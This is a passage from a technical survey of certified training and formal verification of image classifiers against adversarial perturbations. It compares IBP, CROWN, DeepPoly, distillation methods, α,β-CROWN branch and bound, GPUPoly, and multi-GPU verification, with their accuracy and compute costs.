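The ½ appears because, at the start of training, a ReLU halves an interval's width on average. With Xavier initialisation, a common way to choose starting weights, a layer with n inputs per neuron widens the intervals by a factor of ¼√n. For n = 1,024 the factor is 8, so six such layers would widen the intervals 262,144 times. One fully connected layer in Shi and colleagues' experiments had 32,768 inputs per neuron, which gives a factor of 45.25. In earlier work, much of the long warm-up went into shrinking the weights until the intervals had a reasonable width. Shi and colleagues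 instead draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

The other cause is that IBP training turns too many neurons off. If a neuron's input is negative over the whole perturbation set, its output is always 0 and its interval has no width. Turning neurons off is therefore an easy way to tighten the bounds, but it leaves fewer neurons to distinguish between classes. A shorter warm-up worsens this imbalance between active and inactive neurons. Shi and colleagues reduced it by adding batch normalisation after every layer with weights, which rescales the layer's values and centres them near zero. They also penalised exploding intervals and unbalanced neurons during warm-up.

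With these changes, a network trained for 160 epochs could be certified on 34.97% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and one trained for 80 epochs could be certified on 17.64% of TinyImageNet images. Both results beat earlier ones that took hundreds or thousands of epochs, and total training computation fell by a factor of 20 to 60. No change to the bounds since IBP has reduced training computation by as much.

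Current schedules are slightly longer again. The benchmark runs on CIFAR-10 use 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255, half of them for warm-up. Adversarial training can be much shorter. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 8/255 for 30 epochs, and it kept 42.55% accuracy under strong attack, compared with 35.93% for a 240-epoch PGD network from the benchmark. So although an IBP step takes less time than an adversarial training step, a full IBP run may not be faster.

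### The paradox of certified training

If training adapts a network to its bounds, tighter bounds should constrain the network less and leave it more accurate. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by training one small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST at ε = 0.3, using the same relaxation for training and certification. Tightness in the table is their area measure for an ordinarily trained network. The last two columns describe how each loss behaves as the weights change.

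| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | No | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Yes | Yes |

The loosest relaxation gave the best network and the two tightest gave the worst. Results on three other datasets followed the same pattern. IBP was ahead in every case except one fully connected network for FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), where CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 points. These tests used a version of CROWN-IBP that keeps its own bound throughout training. The usual version shifts to IBP during training and can often outperform IBP.

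The hBox relaxation handles stable neurons exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ones, so its bounds are never looser than IBP's. With the same weights, hBox therefore certifies every image that IBP certifies, and the best possible hBox network is at least as good as the best possible IBP network. Yet training with hBox gave a result 3.1 points worse than training with IBP, which means that the optimisation failed to find better weights that exist.

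Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to jumps in the loss and to its sensitivity to small changes in the weights. A network with one neuron shows how a jump arises. Let

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1

with x between −1 and 1 and w a weight to be trained. The ReLU's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. For any w between −1 and 1 the true minimum of y is 1. CROWN picks 0 as the slope of the lower line when w is zero or negative, which gives the exact lower bound of 1. As soon as w is above zero, the slope switches to 1 and the lower bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, although the network has hardly changed.

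Gradient descent can't detect such a jump in advance, because a gradient describes the loss only at the current weights. At w = 0.01, for example, the bound is 0.01 and following the gradient increases w, although reducing w by 0.01 would restore the bound to 1. CROWN can jump at any neuron whose range is centred on zero, and hBox at any neuron whose lower limit reaches zero. IBP has no jumps, and neither does Fast-Lin, whose two slopes approach 1 or 0 smoothly as a neuron becomes stable.

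Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Suppose training shifts the first layer's weights by an amount δ in some direction. With IBP, the bounds are linear in δ (degree 1) wherever no ReLU changes state. With Fast-Lin and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) of the upper line is a ratio of two quantities that depend on δ, and each later layer multiplies and adds such ratios. In a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the result is, in the worst case, a ratio of polynomials of degree 60,000. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. CROWN-IBP computes its slopes from interval bounds, which lowers the worst-case degree for the same network to 20,100.

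The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment with deliberately damaged versions of IBP. In one version, Jovanović and colleagues widened every neuron's range by 1 on each side, and the network reached an average certified accuracy of 80.0%. In the others, the widening varied between 0 and 1, which made the bounds tighter, but it jumped repeatedly as the range shifted. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 81.8%, so the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed any harm from the jumps. With a hundred times as many jumps it was 79.9%, and with a thousand times as many it fell to 57.0%, with large differences between runs. A moderate number of jumps seems to be harmless. The number that a real relaxation causes depends on the network, so it is hard to say how much of CROWN's 16.6-point deficit comes from jumps and how much from sensitivity.

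The researchers tried to repair each relaxation by generating variants that removed jumps or reduced sensitivity, but the changes usually made another property worse, and no variant trained a better network than IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

If the problem lies in the shape of the loss, changing the shape should let tight bounds win. Balauca and colleagues replaced the loss at the current weights θ by its average over random changes to the weights:

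L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ

They call this Gaussian loss smoothing. In the one-neuron example, the smoothed bound falls gradually from 1 as w approaches zero, passes through roughly 0.5 and keeps falling, so the gradient near zero reflects the drop. Smoothing also makes narrow local minima shallower, but the amount of noise has to be right. On a small network whose loss the researchers plotted, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

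Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues tried two approximations. The more faithful one uses no gradients. It draws 128 random changes to the weights, computes the loss after adding and after subtracting each, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered it. When both were trained this way, DeepPoly beat IBP at every radius on tiny MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. DeepPoly trained this way beat IBP with ordinary gradient training only at the smaller radii, by 0.3 points on MNIST at 0.1 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and lost by about 3 points at the larger ones. The smoothed runs had the advantage of starting from adversarially trained networks.

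DeepPoly training on MNIST used 3.6 GPU-hours per epoch, or 540 for the full run, which is a great deal for such a small network. An advantage of the method is that it works with bounds that have no usable gradient. α-CROWN, an even tighter relaxation that adjusts the lower slopes to suit each problem, certified 85.15% on a network with 1,100 parameters, compared with 85.00% for smoothed DeepPoly and 82.46% for IBP. DeepPoly with ordinary gradients certified only 68.47% on that network. Both DeepPoly runs used the same relaxation, so the large improvement from smoothing supports the explanation that the optimisation was at fault.

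The faster approximation, which only doubles the training time, averages the gradients at two random perturbations of the weights. In theory it may miss jumps altogether, because a gradient next to a jump doesn't reflect it, but it worked well enough to train networks with five layers. The table compares it with MTL-IBP on identical networks at small radii. Balauca and colleagues give no MTL-IBP training times for the two larger networks.

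| Dataset and ε | Parameters | MTL-IBP | Smoothed DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 166,000 | 96.25%, 0.7 GPU-hours | 97.15%, 70 GPU-hours |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.25 million | 97.17% | 97.61%, 330 GPU-hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 281,000 | 53.81%, 3.2 GPU-hours | 54.91%, 350 GPU-hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.25 million | 56.36% | 59.34%, 700 GPU-hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.17 million | 18.07%, 4.3 GPU-hours | 19.73%, 880 GPU-hours |

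Tight bounds did better in all five comparisons, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. Where both times are known, tight bounds took at least a hundred times as many GPU-hours. For TinyImageNet, the ratio would be even higher on equal hardware, because the DeepPoly runs used faster GPUs.

The paradox was weaker on these networks even before smoothing. On the CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 parameters, DeepPoly with ordinary gradients certified 53.16%, compared with 45.36% for plain IBP, and smoothing added another 1.75 points. Balauca and colleagues used a complete verifier for every network, whereas Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Balauca and colleagues also used smaller radii here. Part of the original paradox may therefore be specific to large radii, where even smoothed DeepPoly does worse than IBP. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified 25.25%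 on the five-layer network, against 29.12% for IBP. Training the finished IBP network further with smoothed DeepPoly raised its result only to 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius leaves so many neurons unstable that only the strong constraints of IBP make the network verifiable.

For most purposes, the extra computation would be more useful for training a larger network with looser bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the seven-layer network that Mao and colleagues trained with MTL-IBP in ten hours has a certified accuracy of 64.41%, compared with 59.34% for the smoothed DeepPoly network, which took 700 hours. Balauca and colleagues expect tight bounds to improve the seven-layer network too, but testing this still takes too much computation. Where the network has to be small anyway, as in their examples of aircraft control and embedded medical devices, a few hundred GPU-hours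 for an extra point of certified accuracy could well be reasonable.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

The newest improvements keep the interval bounds and change the other part of the loss. They use knowledge distillation, in which a trained network, the teacher, guides the training of a second one, the student. Adversarially trained networks make good teachers because they are more accurate than certified ones and resist attacks better, even though verifiers can prove little about them.

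De Palma introduced CC-DIST, which trains the student's activations just before the last layer to resemble the teacher's. It penalises the worst-case squared difference between the teacher's activations on the unaltered image and the student's over the perturbation set. This worst case is again too hard to compute, so the method estimates it by blending the student's activations at an attacked input with interval bounds on them. CC-DIST adds this penalty to the loss of CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that blends scores at an attacked input with interval bounds on the scores before computing a loss.

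Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on a simpler idea. They kept the structure of MTL-IBP and replaced its attack loss:

(1 − α) × KL(teacher at x, student at x′) + α × IBP loss

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student's probabilities for the attacked image x′ have to match the teacher's for the original image x. This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", the student's ideal lead for "cat" over "dog" is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The usual attack loss has no such target, because it keeps falling as the lead grows. Melis and colleagues think this difference makes the combined loss easier to optimise.

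The teacher adds little computation. An AD-CERT step takes (M + 2)T plus one forward pass through the teacher. The teacher also needs training, which took Mao and colleagues about eight hours for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but the same teacher can be used to train any number of students.

Each cell in the table gives the standard accuracy followed by the certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
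|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 35.97%, 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55%, 64.60% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 43.78%, 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in all three columns, and CC-DIST has the highest standard accuracy. The certified gains over MTL-IBP are all below one percentage point. Most of CC-DIST's 7.8-point lead over MTL-IBP in standard accuracy on TinyImageNet comes from different training settings. In De Palma's own runs, MTL-IBP reached 41.20% without a teacher and 43.85% with one.

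Repeated runs better show what a teacher contributes. Over six runs, De Palma found that CC-DIST raised the average certified accuracy of CC-IBP from 63.51% to 64.43% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 26.45% to 27.61% on TinyImageNet. Both gains exceed the variation between runs. At 8/255 only standard accuracy improved reliably.

It is less clear which kind of distillation is better. When Melis and colleagues ran both methods in the same software with the same teacher, AD-CERT beat CC-DIST by 5.4 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But they used settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST scored 59.80%, well below De Palma's own results. They accept that more tuning might narrow the gap.

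Students can be far easier to certify than their teachers. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, De Palma certified 64.4% for the student and 1.2% for the teacher. The teacher classified 88.23% of unaltered test images correctly and the student 81.55%, so the gain in certifiability came with a loss of about 7 points of accuracy. At 8/255, the loss was 23 points.

All these results come from the standard seven-layer network, which served as both teacher and student. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy has risen from the 34.97% that Shi and colleagues reported in 2021 to 35.84% with AD-CERT in 2026. SortNet, a network with a built-in limit on its sensitivity, reaches 40.39% at the same radius. De Palma also trained the seven-layer network on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. With CC-DIST, it classified 28.62% of the test images correctly and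 had a certified accuracy of 14.12% at ε = 1/255. De Palma didn't try distillation with the other training methods on this dataset because it would have taken too much computation.

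## Verifying a trained network: search time and GPU memory

Certifying a trained network often takes longer than training it. The best certified accuracies come from complete verifiers, which search through cases until they reach an answer or run out of time. They spend much of that time on a few percent of the test images, often without reaching an answer.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

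In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the proof translates 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time.

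A simple construction shows how a network can encode one. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the network computes

1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

This is 0 for the one assignment that breaks the clause (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1) and 1 for the other seven. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting all three to ½ would satisfy the formula without being a real answer. The network therefore subtracts a penalty for each variable:

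x − ReLU(2x − 1)

The penalty is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network adds up the clauses and subtracts the penalties, so its output reaches the number of clauses only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Proving that the output always stays below that number proves that no solution exists, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and one per variable.

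Unstable neurons make verification difficult. Once each one is fixed as on or off, the network is linear over the remaining inputs, and a linear programme finds the worst case quickly. But k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of states, which is about a million for 20 neurons and more than 10^90 for 300.

### Branch and bound on the two-input network

Real verifiers rarely need to examine every combination, because a bound can settle many of them together. The small network from the DeepPoly paper shows how. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

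y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂)

Back-substitution proved that z is at most 3, but the true maximum is 2. To prove that z never exceeds 2, the verifier can start by splitting on the sign of y₁.

If y₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. The second ReLU's upper line then gives z ≤ ½y₂ + 1 = ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2, which verifies this half without splitting on y₂.

If y₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs y₁ itself, and z ≤ y₁ + ½y₂ + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. This isn't good enough, so the verifier splits again:

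- With y₂ ≥ 0, z = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- With y₂ ≤ 0, z = y₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The proof is complete after three cases instead of four. In a larger network, settling a case while m neurons are still unstable removes up to 2^m combinations. Tighter bounds and a good choice of which neuron to split next both settle cases earlier.

Some verifiers split the range of an input instead of the state of a neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that this works well for control tasks with few inputs, such as aircraft collision avoidance. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would create 2^3,072 regions.

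### How α,β-CROWN shortens the search

α,β-CROWN is the leading complete verifier. It won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025 (Le and Cao, 2026, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*). It starts from CROWN's bounds and improves them.

The α stands for adjustable slopes. CROWN fixes the slope of each lower line at 0 or 1, whereas α-CROWN adjusts it anywhere between the two, using gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. In the two-input network, slopes α₁ and α₂ give

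z ≥ α₁y₁ + α₂y₂

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −2 times the larger slope. CROWN sets both slopes to 1, which gives a lower bound of −2. Reducing both to 0 raises the bound to 0, which is exact. Every slope tried along the way gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting the slopes at any time.

Better slopes can't improve the upper bound of 3, because the upper lines still allow each ReLU to output 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Solving the linear programme exactly also gives 3. The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU is a triangle, and the point at 1.5 lies on its edge, so no method that relaxes each neuron separately over these ranges can prove a bound below 3. The true maximum is lower because y₁ and y₂ can't both be large, and relaxing each neuron separately loses part of that connection.

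In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and some trained for robustness. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between what attacks could break and what faster verifiers could prove. Optimising the same relaxation further would therefore have gained little. To narrow the gap much further, a verifier has to split neurons or relax several of them together.

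The β in the name refers to the constraints that splitting adds. Take the case where y₁ and y₂ are both at least 0, so that z = 2x₁. Over the whole input square, the lower bound on 2x₁ is −2. But at x₁ = −1, y₁ and y₂ add up to −2, so at least one of them is negative and the point lies outside this case. The bound is therefore needlessly low. Within the case, y₁ and y₂ can't be negative, so subtracting any non-negative multiple of them still gives a valid lower bound:

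z ≥ 2x₁ − β₁y₁ − β₂y₂

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0 for every input, so the bound is z ≥ 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN uses gradient methods to find good values of β and the slopes together. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers sometimes had to solve a linear programme for each case, which is much harder to speed up on a GPU.

An extension called BICCOS adds cutting planes, which are constraints inferred from cases the search has already settled. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs where neuron 3 is on and neuron 7 is off. Any remaining counterexample must then have neuron 3 off or neuron 7 on. If s is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, this constraint is s₃ ≤ s₇, and the verifier can add it to every remaining case. Because a cut links several neurons, it can tighten the bound more than single-neuron relaxations can.

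All the cases share the same weights, so a GPU can bound thousands of them in one batch of matrix multiplications. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, ten rounds of splitting covered 49,888 cases. Batching reduces the average time per case, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

Relaxing neurons jointly may avoid the search altogether. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) use a relaxation that includes the products of pairs of neuron values as well as the values themselves. Its bounds matched the exact solution in 95% of cases on 100 test networks. The main obstacle is the size of the matrix it requires, which would have 400 million entries for 10,000 neurons because the method represents each neuron by two variables. Zhang and colleagues approximate the matrix using two columns of numbers, which would reduce it to 40,000 entries. Solving time then grew roughly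 linearly with network size in their tests. However, the smaller problem can have false optima that don't give valid bounds, so the method has to prove separately that it found the true optimum. The test networks were also small enough for an exact solver, so the results don't yet show whether the approach can replace branching on image classifiers.

### Certification times

Melis and colleagues timed both training and certification for AD-CERT, their teacher-guided training method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, training took 26,600 seconds and certifying the test set took 261,000 seconds, almost ten times as long. All the times in the table come from the same type of hardware, a partition of an A100 graphics card.

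| Dataset and ε | Training | Certification | Certification ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3 hours | 13 minutes | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 hours | 15 hours | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 hours | 73 hours | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 hours | 9.9 hours | 2.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25 hours | 43 hours | 1.7 |

The verifier skips images that the network already misclassifies or that an attack can make it misclassify. It then tries IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN in turn, and starts branch and bound only if all three fail. Branch and bound stops after 400 seconds, and the overall limit is 1,000 seconds per image.

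Most images need very little of this time. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 68.39% of the images withstood the attack and the verifier certified 65.08%, which leaves 331 images that were undecided or refuted only by the verifier. If branch and bound ran to its 400-second limit on all of them, they took 37 of the 73 hours. At 8/255 there were 85 such images, which would take 9.4 of the 9.9 hours under the same assumption. The total therefore depends heavily on the time limit and on how many images are neither easily attacked nor easily certified.

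Adversarially trained networks have far more of these images. Melis and colleagues also tried to certify the teachers, one for each row of the table. With 1,000 seconds allowed per image, the verifier certified none of the first ten images for any teacher. The CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 withstood the attack on 72.41% of the test images. Spending the full 1,000 seconds on each of those would take 84 days and would probably certify few of them.

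### What tuning costs and what makes it cheaper

These times multiply when researchers compare many training settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) did this on an unusually large scale in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They trained 300 networks for each training method and benchmark, using an optimiser that chose each new combination of settings based on earlier results. They wanted to find the best available trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy rather than a single best network. Each cell in the table gives the GPU-hours for this search, followed by those for complete verification of the selected networks.

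| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96, 226 | 159, 494 | 758, 408 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318, 752 | 457, 202 | 1,568, 210 |
| SABR | 227, 1,590 | 297, 518 | 1,495, 888 |
| MTL-IBP | 237, 1,315 | 340, 391 | 1,577, 208 |

Together these runs took about 14,700 hours on H100 cards, or 20 months on a single card. Training took most of the time on TinyImageNet, because the images are larger, while verification took most of it on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the long verification time to the small radius, where complete verifiers improve most on faster methods and so do the most work.

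The ten MTL-IBP networks verified at 2/255 took about 131 hours each with the complete verifier, α,β-CROWN. At that rate, verifying all 300 networks would have taken four and a half years. The researchers instead compared the networks by the share of images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify, and ran α,β-CROWN only on those with the best trade-offs. Where several of these were almost identical, they verified only one.

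This shortcut can miss good networks. Among the networks that Kaulen and colleagues verified both ways, the rankings by fast and complete verification had an average correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the same order. At 8/255 the rankings agreed almost perfectly for most methods. The correlation was lowest, at 0.33, for MTL-IBP at 2/255, the setting where complete verification takes longest, but that figure comes from only ten networks with similar results.

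The other large saving came from a shorter time limit. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as a saving of more than ten times, but their figures give a factor of six to seven. The saving comes entirely from images that ran past 100 seconds. Since the change saves at most 900 seconds per image, there must have been at least 4,400 such images for MTL-IBP.

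The shorter limit left the choice of best settings almost unchanged. On TinyImageNet, 250 seconds were enough, which roughly halved the verification time for SABR. Certified accuracy rises with a longer limit, so researchers who want to report the highest figure still have a reason to use 1,000 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should instead aim for networks that are quick to verify. Reducing the number of training runs was riskier. Half the runs usually gave a good approximation, but some important improvements appeared only in the last quarter.

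The tuning itself paid off. Each cell below gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy.

| Method and benchmark | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
| SABR, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.58%, 20.96% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
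| MTL-IBP, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

SABR gained almost eight points of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet with no change to the method. The tuned MTL-IBP network also beats AD-CERT's 28.19% on that dataset, although AD-CERT uses a teacher. AD-CERT was only lightly tuned, so it may be able to exceed that figure. At 8/255, by contrast, heavy tuning hardly changed certified accuracy, which suggests these methods are close to their limit there.

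Some of these gains are probably specific to the test images. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings by their test-set results, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method's test results were worse. Earlier certified accuracies are likely to be too high as well where researchers chose settings on the test set.

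### Variation between training seeds

Two training runs with identical settings produce different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Judging a method fairly therefore takes several runs, each with its own training and certification. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, three runs would take about 240 hours.

With certified training, certified accuracy usually varies little between networks trained with the same method. Melis and colleagues trained three networks per method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found standard deviations of 0.15 percentage points for AD-CERT, 0.32 for CC-DIST and 0.90 for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found variation of at most 0.5 points in their tests. But many published improvements are no larger than this variation. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, AD-CERT averaged 0.73 points more than MTL-IBP, which is less than MTL-IBP's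 standard deviation.

Ordinary training can produce much larger differences. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with five minutes for each. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy.

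The choice of radius is probably part of the explanation. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. So if two networks differ by only 0.001 in the radius at which certification starts to fail, their certified shares at a fixed radius near 0.007 can differ by about 30 points. On photographs of frost on Mars, where the share fell more slowly, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

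Le and Cao divided the 100 test images into two halves. Networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, so luck with the test images doesn't explain the MNIST result. This pattern was much weaker on the Mars images.

Le and Cao conclude that the 28.9-point variation between seeds casts doubt on 11 papers that report smaller gains, of 2 to 10 points. That conclusion is too strong for certified training, which restricts the network during training and varies much less between seeds. Their experiment is also a small first study, with one architecture and 100 images per network. It is more useful as a warning to anyone verifying an ordinarily trained network, because retraining with a new seed could change the result from mostly certified to mostly unknown.

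### GPUPoly and networks with a million neurons

Faster hardware helps only if the verifier can make use of it. Müller and colleagues' verifier, GPUPoly, computes the same bounds as DeepPoly but organises the work for a GPU. GPUPoly is incomplete because it computes bounds once and doesn't search.

To skip the zero coefficients in convolutional networks, GPUPoly works out in advance which earlier neurons can affect a given neuron and packs only their coefficients into small dense blocks, which GPUs multiply very efficiently. The CPU version of DeepPoly instead stores a separate index for every non-zero coefficient. If the blocks for a layer don't fit in memory, GPUPoly processes them in several portions.

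GPUPoly back-substitutes only the neurons that interval analysis can't show to be stable. It rechecks their ranges during back-substitution and drops each neuron as soon as it is shown to be stable. After each layer, it repeats the interval analysis for later layers using the improved ranges.

GPUPoly also accounts for the rounding errors that many verifiers ignore. It stores each coefficient as a small interval and always rounds outwards, so the bounds hold for any order of additions in the deployed network. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

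On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons and certified training, the median time per image fell from 309 seconds with DeepPoly on a CPU to 4.54 milliseconds, a factor of 68,000. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, it fell from 271 seconds to 0.27 seconds, a factor of about 1,000. The early stopping, which the CPU version lacks, probably accounts for much of the larger speed-up. The next table shows results for larger residual networks, tested on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a 16-gigabyte V100 card.

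| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Certified | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Certified | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Certified | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | Certified | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

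The two ResNet18 networks have the same architecture, but the median verification time is about 23,000 times longer for the adversarially trained one, even at a radius 16 times smaller. Training affects the time far more than network size does, because it determines how many neurons stay unstable. Early stopping usually works on networks with certified training, but verification can take orders of magnitude longer on images where it fails, which the median does not reflect.

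The 34-layer network with the 34.5-millisecond verification time classifies only 35.6% of the images correctly. The adversarially trained networks are far more accurate, and tight bounds proved many of their answers at the tiny radius of 1/500, where CROWN-IBP proved none. But at almost seven minutes per image, certifying all 10,000 test images on the adversarially trained ResNet18 would take more than a month.

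### Splitting one network across several GPUs

The coefficient matrices of a wide network may not fit on one GPU. Companies that train large language models face a similar problem and divide each model among many GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of these companies' techniques to the software behind α,β-CROWN and tested them on two A40 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices, so each card stores and computes half of every divided layer. Fully sharded data parallelism, or sharding, divides only the stored weights and keeps the coefficient matrices whole on both cards. Each card collects the missing half of a layer's weights just before computing that layer and deletes it afterwards. The table gives peak memory.

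| Technique and network | One card | Each of two cards |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Sharding, four layers of 8,192 neurons | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| Sharding, eight layers of 4,096 neurons | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| Sharding during branch and bound, small MNIST network | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |

Tensor parallelism saves the most memory, but its bounds become looser as the network gets deeper. When a ReLU lies between two divided layers, CROWN needs that neuron's range, and computing it by back-substitution would require the cards to exchange data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use IBP for these ranges instead. On a two-layer MNIST network, the bounds matched the single-card bounds to seven decimal places. With four layers they differed by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. The bounds are still sound, but a lower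 bound on a class score that is 792 below CROWN's is almost certainly useless for a proof.

Sharding left the bounds identical to the last bit, because each card performs the same arithmetic as before. It cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. On networks with layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer, it saved almost no memory, because temporary storage for exchanging weights took up as much as sharding freed.

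Sharding the weights saved no memory during branch and bound. The small MNIST network has about 1.5 megabytes of weights, but its adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. α,β-CROWN keeps separate slopes for each neuron, each case in the batch and each output it bounds. Increasing the batch from 512 to 4,096 cases raised peak memory from 212 to 1,537 megabytes, or about 0.37 megabytes per extra case, so four extra cases need about as much memory as all the network's weights. The slopes also took up far more memory than the weights in a much larger residual network for CIFAR-100, which had about 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes.

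Early tests suggested that sharding reduced memory during branch and bound by a factor of 27. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced the apparent saving to a setting that automatically enlarged the batch on one card but not on two. It disappeared once both versions processed the same cases.

A proposed next step is to divide the slopes among the GPUs. If the network is small enough for each GPU to hold a full copy, another option is to give each GPU its own share of the cases. This would also shorten the search, which dividing the slopes doesn't do. But doubling the number of GPUs at most about doubles the number of cases they can process in the same time, and one more unstable neuron can, at worst, double the number of cases.

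## Which architectures bound-based methods can handle

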